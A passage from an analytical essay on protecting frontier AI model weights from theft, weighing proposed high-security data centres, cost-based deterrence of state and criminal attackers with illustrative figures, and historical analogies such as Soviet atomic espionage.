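That may be too late for the models that most need it. SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* mainly considers a company close to automating its own AI research, and notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI research reaches that point. Six months is also a long wait if a company learns only after training that its model is exceptionally dangerous.

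RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a narrower design that a government or company could start building now. It is for running finished models, not for training them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts joined by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would keep the most critical components very simple and prove mathematically that they behave as intended.

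RAND considers the design achievable with proven technology, which seems at odds with the Task Force's worries about chips. RAND is probably more optimistic because it has made the problem much smaller by designing a data centre with limited connectivity, software that does not change and tightly restricted physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints limit general use. A developer could not train its next model there or easily serve the public from it. Nobody has yet tested a finished building against a capable attacker, and RAND advises beginning with detailed designs and prototypes.

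Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year national programme, coordinated by the White House, covering software, hardware, personnel, facilities and shared services. For example, the research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically, and government laboratories would share techniques for making chips resist tampering. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them through previously unknown flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and the owners would have to fix any weaknesses found.

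The most expensive part of Nevo's proposal is a set of SL5 data centres. The proposal would start with a feasibility study and small prototypes that run models but do not train them. Full-scale construction would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and operate them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

Nevo argues that the market will not pay for this security. A back door that a foreign state plants for a future war does not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security risks falling behind rivals that do not. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) likewise want Washington to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

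### The dispute over feasibility

Brundage hopes that theft could cost more than recreating a model, because the weights are large and few people need direct access to them. He also points to things that people already protect while keeping them available for use. The private keys behind secure websites would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while the internet relies on them. Nuclear weapons have to be ready at short notice, and no one has stolen one and used it against a city.

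The comparison with keys is encouraging but inexact. An important signing key can be kept in a vault most of the time, while a popular model has to run constantly on thousands of chips in several buildings, with engineers regularly changing the software around it. Brundage's argument is more convincing for a few especially sensitive models that a company uses sparingly, and he does not suggest locking up every system. He also excludes most research secrets from his claim because they leak too easily.

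Brundage sets out much of the opposing case himself. He writes that security slows research because fewer people can contribute when fewer can use the weights, and mistakes last longer when teams cannot discuss their work. Thiergart agrees that the strict separation of information in secret government programmes would be prohibitive for AI companies, and doubts that leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert.

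Competition makes even a modest slowdown damaging. A company that works 10% more slowly loses a little over a month of progress in a year. A 50% slowdown, which Brundage calls untenable, would lose it six months, and he estimates that no company is more than a few months ahead of its nearest rival. If only one company tightened its security, it could therefore leave a less secure competitor in the lead, and a state would then steal the better model from that competitor.

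Rules that applied to every company would remove much of that disadvantage. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of raising security across the industry, drawing on American rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health care. They rated only government-enforced standards as likely to achieve a high level of security, including against states, but expected those standards to burden companies the most. Rules that covered only American companies would still leave foreign competitors free to move faster.

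The hardware is another reason for doubt. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Brundage said that confidential computing did not yet work at the scale of production models and that nobody had tested it enough to trust it against serious attackers. Newer chips have reduced the problem of scale more than the lack of testing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society still ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among priorities for AI security. They ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that could gain from its recommendations, although RAND put it through independent review.

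A determined state can also break into well-protected places. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management, and Stuxnet reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz despite serious precautions.

The Stuxnet attack on Natanz is less discouraging for weight security than it first appears, because the attackers had to get only a small program in, whereas a weight thief has to get terabytes out. A cap on outgoing data would hinder the thief but would not have stopped Stuxnet. The plant's isolation also slowed the attackers, who apparently had to recruit an engineer first. The Office of Personnel Management breach is a more worrying precedent because the attackers stole data, though personnel records are far smaller than a frontier model.

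Thiergart's claim that defenders can make attacks "a lot more expensive" seems well supported. Brundage's stronger claim could be right for a small number of isolated models, but no one has built the system that would test it.

A state's reservation price is also a better target than recreation cost, because it determines whether the state would find the theft worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, a state could spend up to $54 million to steal a model with a seven-month lead, before allowing for exposed tools or punishment. The guessed cost of a training run was $1.6 billion, so a defence could make that theft not worthwhile long before it met Brundage's standard. But a state without the chips to train its own model might find theft worthwhile even if it cost more than a training run.

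### What the defender spends and what the attacker must add

Building Nevo's data centres would be a hopeless way to drain a rival's budget. If they cost $30 billion, an invented figure within the stated range, and forced a state to replace a $10 million operation with a $1 billion one, the defender would spend about $30 for every extra dollar the attacker spent. The defender also has to pay at every site, whether or not an attack comes, while the attacker pays only if it goes ahead.

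But the $30 billion is meant to protect the models, and it looks smaller compared with what they cost to build and run. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimate that the biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. The $30 billion is 4.5% of that, and the data centres would protect many successive models against several states at once.

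Delay could cost companies more than guards and shielding do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its value. If secure construction added three months and the loss were proportional, the delay would cost about $125 million per site. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and sometimes impossible to add later. Many sites are now under construction, so each year of waiting leaves more buildings that owners will have to alter or rule out for sensitive work.

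Several of the measures cost very little by comparison. Requiring approval by two people, deleting spare copies, capping outgoing data and checking a sample of answers need no new buildings or new kind of chip. The six measures that Gekker and colleagues' experts rated most cost-effective, which included shared guidance, better standards for test attacks and incident response plans, involve no new hardware either. A developer near SL3 could probably use such measures to raise an attacker's costs considerably for a small part of what SL5 would cost, as long as insiders did not remain an easy alternative.

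These measures may help most by slowing the attacker down, because the stolen model's lead shrinks while the theft goes on. A large intelligence service can find another $50 million, but it cannot easily recruit two trusted engineers faster or copy a model more quickly than the building's limit on outgoing data allows.

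## Which attackers would be deterred

A defence that slows copying or closes the easy routes will not discourage every thief equally. People who think about weight theft tend to hold one of three positions:

- No feasible cost would deter a top-tier state.
- Higher costs would deter lower-tier attackers, but not top-tier states.
- Higher costs would also make top-tier states try less often, later or against fewer targets.

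Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think companies cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He disagrees with them but considers their view reasonable, because attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once.

The claim that no cost would deter a top-tier state holds only if the state values the weights far more than any operation could cost it and no practical defence could make the theft unlikely to succeed.

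### Two illustrative states

The figures below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real country.

| Quantity | Top-tier state | Lower-tier state |
|---|---|---|
| Added value, V | $20 billion | $500 million |
| Chance of success, p | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Marginal cost, C | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Capability burn, B | $200 million | $5 million |
| Chance of being caught and identified, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
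| Damage from the response, D | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Expected gain, pV | $6 billion | $200 million |
| Expected loss, C + B + qD | $2.2 billion | $65 million |

Both states go ahead. The top-tier state's reservation price is $4.8 billion, almost five times what the operation costs. The next table shows how much each quantity alone would have to change to deter each state.

| Quantity | Top-tier state stops at | Lower-tier state stops at |
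|---|---|---|
| p | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| V | $7.3 billion | $163 million |
| C | $4.8 billion | $145 million |
| B | $4 billion | $140 million |
| D | $9.6 billion | $370 million |
| q | Never: even certainty is not enough | Never: even certainty is not enough |

Raising the operation's cost alone looks hopeless against the top-tier state. The example already sets C at RAND's $1 billion ceiling for an OC5 operation, and the developer would have to raise it by another $3.8 billion to deter the state. Cutting p from 0.3 to 0.11 would have the same effect and is easier to imagine. An SL5 data centre would achieve this if nine out of ten top-priority operations against it failed, but not if only eight did.

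Smaller improvements can also deter a state together when neither would alone. If a defence halves p to 0.15 and doubles C to $2 billion, the state expects to gain $3 billion and lose $3.2 billion, so it stops.

The result depends just as much on V. If the weights were worth only $3 billion, the state would expect to gain $900 million and lose $2.2 billion, so it would not attempt the theft even with no improvement in the defence. In the invented examples from the discussion of V, a seven-month lead is worth $180 million and a twelve-month lead about $600 million, and no state would spend $1 billion on either. A value of $20 billion makes sense only for a state that expects much more than a short lead in ordinary use, perhaps because the model would speed up the state's own AI research.

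Defences near SL3 do not deter a top-tier state even from the smaller prize, a seven-month lead. Suppose a $10 million OC4 operation has a 30% chance of success, exposes tools worth $5 million and carries an expected penalty of $20 million. The state's expected costs total $35 million, less than the $54 million it expects to gain from the lead. If better security forced the state to mount a $1 billion operation instead, the theft would cost far more than the expected gain. Higher costs could therefore plausibly deter even the strongest states from stealing an ordinary frontier model. They would have much less effect on a state that believed one particular model would decide its future.

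### Why lower-tier attackers give up sooner

The two states in the example would give up at almost the same chance of success, 11% and 13%. The lower-tier state gives up sooner because the same defence reduces its chance much further. A defence that leaves a top-tier state with a 30% chance might leave a lower-tier state with 5%. At 5%, the lower-tier state expects to gain $25 million and lose $65 million. It could try a bigger operation, but a $50 million operation would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 21%, and even with the money, the state could not quickly get the specialists to achieve that.

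This result depends heavily on punishment, which makes up $50 million of the lower-tier state's $65 million expected loss. A state that expected no punishment would lose only $15 million on average, so it would still try with a 5% chance of success. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions and has less to fear from new ones. To deter a state in that position by denial alone, a developer would have to reduce the state's chance of success to below 3%.

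It also takes more than SL3 to deter most lower-tier states, because RAND's OC4 grade covers many of the world's intelligence agencies.

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that companies will have a significantly harder time protecting their weights if their own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. A government that can send police to a data centre avoids most of the costs in the decision rule.

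### Fewer attempts by the strongest states

A top-tier state that still considers theft worthwhile may have to ration it. RAND's definition of SL4 refers to leading states that can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but even those states carry out OC5 operations infrequently. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would therefore limit a top-tier state to stealing weights occasionally rather than routinely.

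Suppose a state wants every new model from five developers, each of which releases four a year. If OC4 operations are enough, the state can attempt all 20 thefts each year, and with a 40% success rate it expects eight to succeed. If each theft requires an OC5 operation and the state can spare one a year for AI companies, a 30% success rate means about one theft every three years. Stolen models go out of date within months, so the state would have no useful copy for most of that time.

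The state would save its one operation for the most valuable model it could find, and a single model that greatly accelerated research might be all it needed. AI could also let an intelligence service run more large operations with the same staff. If one leading developer stayed near SL3, the state could keep stealing from that company cheaply.

Even so, the claim that higher costs reduce the number of attempts is easier to defend than the claim that they stop top-tier states entirely. The first claim requires only that a state's best people remain scarce, however much the state values the weights.

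### Soviet atomic espionage

People usually cite the Soviet theft of atomic secrets as evidence that a determined state will get what it wants. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, was highly secret. According to an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, military espionage became an extremely high priority for the Soviet Union once the United States entered the war at the end of 1941.

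*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees. They supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, and having it from two sources reassured Soviet scientists that it was not American disinformation. The Soviet Union copied this design for its first test, in August 1949, four years after the first American one.

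Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb project are around two years. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, which implies a saving of two to three years. The Federation of American Scientists repeats estimates of about two years.

Forecasts made before the test offer a rough check. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast of a Soviet bomb in about 1951. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton thought 1952 was the earliest likely date and said he would not be surprised if it took until 1970.

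Michael Gordin, another historian, questions whether the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and rechecked the stolen data so laboriously. But he accepts that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet programme, wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research" (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). A saving of about two years seems likely, although Holloway's figure is a historian's judgement, not a calculation.

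Two years may have mattered a great deal. In 1948, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that without the spying, the Korean War would have been substantially more likely to start later or not at all.

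However, the case is weak evidence of whether high costs deter a state, because the Soviet Union's costs were low. Its most important spies acted mainly from conviction. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the project, approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to help.

The chance of being caught was also modest. Time's *Worse Than Murder* reports that investigators found the name of Klaus Fuchs, the other leading spy, in a notebook four years before his arrest but missed its significance. Historians identified a fourth spy at the Los Alamos laboratory, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only after 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

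Punishment fell mostly on the spies rather than the Soviet state. Britain sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison. American investigators knew about Hall from decoded Soviet cables, but the government did not prosecute him because a trial would have revealed that it could read the cables.

The Manhattan Project's security was heavy but partly aimed at the wrong people. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried about German spies and about Congress finding out how much he was spending. He later argued that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than finding disloyal employees. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies and were hostile to each other. The project also needed the best scientists it could get, and many of the world's best sympathised with the Soviet Union.

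Atomic espionage was much closer to stealing an AI company's research methods than to stealing its weights. A physicist could memorise the principle of a bomb and carry the drawings in a bag, but nobody can memorise terabytes of weights. A cap on outgoing data could be very effective against someone copying weights, though it would have been useless against Fuchs.

The Soviet Union still had a lot of work to do after stealing the bomb design. The New York Review of Books describes how it obtained uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and used prison labour to mine more in Central Asia. By contrast, a state with enough chips could run stolen weights within weeks. But a stolen model may lose most of its advantage in half a year, while a bomb design stays useful for decades.

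The comparison holds up well in one respect, which is that stolen information can weaken controls on materials. The Western allies had tried to slow the Soviet Union by buying up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The stolen plutonium design let the Soviet Union get round this, because its poorer ore was good enough to produce plutonium. Export controls on AI chips have a similar weakness if a state can steal a finished model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controls on materials and controls on information may work best together.

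### Nuclear weapons themselves

Several states have built nuclear weapons at enormous expense, but none is known to have acquired them by stealing finished ones. Brundage attributes this to the billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years that governments have spent protecting these weapons, which makes building one cheaper than stealing one, or at least less likely to get the people involved killed.

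Security only partly explains why states have not stolen nuclear warheads. The owner would probably soon notice that a warhead was missing, and could respond with war, so both q and D are far higher than for a copied file. V is also lower than it first appears, because a state that wants a lasting deterrent needs an arsenal it can maintain and replace, which one stolen warhead does not provide. By contrast, a state that steals one copy of a model's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow. These differences could explain the absence of warhead theft even if the bunkers were much easier to enter.

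States that would not steal a warhead have stolen the knowledge needed to make one. The Soviet Union did this, and A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium-enrichment equipment from the Netherlands to Pakistan. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Khan the most significant nuclear spy outside the Manhattan Project. Like those designs, weights can be copied while the original stays in place, although their size makes them harder to carry away.

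### Buying and sharing stolen weights

A state that cannot steal weights itself may be able to get them from someone who has stolen them. Khan's network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so those states did not have to steal it from a Dutch company themselves.

The lower-tier state in the example would not attempt a theft with a 5% chance of success. But if another state offered it the weights for $100 million, it would get something worth $500 million with little risk of failure. Even with the same expected penalty of $50 million, it would come out $350 million ahead. Deterring weak states from theft therefore does not keep the weights from them if a stronger state is willing to sell.

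The top-tier state has little reason to sell, though. If exposure would cost it $2 billion, a sale that made exposure five percentage points more likely would cost it $100 million on average, which would cancel out the entire sale price. The buyer might also resell the weights or use them carelessly. Banerjee expects only countries racing to build highly advanced AI to want to buy, and a thief would usually rather keep its lead over them. Sharing a copy with a close ally seems more likely than an open market, because the thief gains political loyalty and keeps some control over what happens to the weights.

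A criminal group would find selling the weights much more attractive because it has little use for a frontier model itself, so the sale price determines most of V. At a price of $100 million, a 5% chance of success is worth $5 million, which would justify a $1 million operation if the group does not fear arrest. State buyers therefore give weak attackers a reason to try, which makes it more important that companies can stop them.

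### Contractors and better-equipped amateurs

The line between top-tier states and lower-tier attackers also blurs when they work together. A government can lend its tools to a private contractor, which can then mount an operation well beyond its own means. Or a company can steal for commercial reasons while its government knows and does nothing. Distillation by Chinese companies may be an example, since the NSA, CISA and FBI believe the Chinese government probably knew about it. Sanctions on such a company may have little effect on its government, which can also deny involvement.

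Criminals can also sell states access to a network. Anthropic reports that many criminals steal data and later resell their access to the victim's network. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and used it to take data from about 200 of its customers. If an AI company or one of its suppliers were among such victims, a state could buy the access, which would reduce its costs and leave investigators with a criminal's traces.

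Anthropic adds that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. An attack on a frontier developer that once would have pointed to a handful of governments might now come from a much smaller group, which makes it easier for a state to hide its involvement.

AI also makes weak attackers more capable. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, so this was a legitimate test. Breaking into some of a company's systems is also far easier than copying its weights. But if three people with a good model can match the ten experienced professionals of an OC3 operation,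 RAND's staffing figures are out of date, and a company at SL3 may face many more capable attackers than the scale implies.

A modest improvement in an attacker's skill can undo deterrence. In the example, the lower-tier state doesn't attempt the theft when its chance of success is 5%. If AI raises that chance to 15%, the expected gain becomes $75 million, which exceeds the loss of $65 million, so the state makes the attempt. A developer therefore has to keep improving its defences to deter the same attackers.

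### When a race raises the value of the weights

Better security may make the weights more valuable. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if a rival can easily steal the winner's model, winning a race to advanced AI brings only a short lead and losing does little harm. If theft is difficult, winning is worth more and losing is worse, so states have more reason to race.

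*Peter Jordan's quick takes* argues that nobody would gain a profit or a military advantage from training a model if anyone could steal it, and that the first company or country to reach advanced AI could dominate everyone else if theft were impossible.

The argument is sound for the extremes but probably weaker in between. AI companies already invest enormous sums even though top-tier states could probably defeat their security. They can do this because a foreign intelligence service with a secret copy of the weights does not take their customers. A government that wants a military lead has more reason to care about theft, and the effect on it could be real.

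If V grows faster than the attacker's costs, p has to keep falling to deter the state. Suppose V doubles every year in the top-tier example, while better security and stronger threats raise the state's expected loss by 50% a year. After two years, V is $80 billion and the expected loss is just under $5 billion. The state is then deterred only if its chance of success is below about 6%, compared with 11% at the start.

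V can also rise suddenly. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA warned that recent undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A state with a large store of its rivals' encrypted messages might pay billions for a model that could repeat those discoveries. But it might not need the weights, since a written account of the method would be much smaller and easier to steal.

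Researchers disagree about whether theft makes such a race more dangerous. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the risk is greatest when competitors are hostile, they know about each other's projects, and the leader is only slightly ahead. Spying tends to produce all three conditions. In another model, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a close race can be safer than a very uneven one, because a state that is far behind may see neglecting safety as its only chance to win. In both models, hostility adds to the danger, and the discovery of a theft would almost certainly increase hostility.

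### The value of deterring only weaker attackers

Suppose ten lower-tier attackers each have a 20% chance of stealing a model and one top-tier state has a 30% chance. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. If better security deters all ten lower-tier attackers but does not affect the top-tier state, the chance falls to 30%.

It also matters who steals the weights. Banerjee thinks hacktivists might publish them because they believe software should be open, but that a state probably wouldn't, since it would suffer diplomatically if the theft became known. Publication cannot be undone, and it would give every criminal and terrorist group with enough chips access to the model. A top-tier state also has good reason to keep a dangerous model from spreading because it has its own cities and computer networks to protect, while a criminal group may see no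 reason to be careful.

Banerjee does not worry much about weak attackers, arguing that states would be worse. That is correct for a government mainly concerned with its lead over one powerful rival, because deterring twenty weaker countries does not protect the lead if the rival can still steal the model. But the same government also has to protect its hospitals, banks and power stations from everyone else, so it matters a great deal how many people hold an unrestricted copy. A company at SL4 could still lose its weights to a top-tier state, but it would keep them from most of the attackers likely to use them for extortion or give them away.
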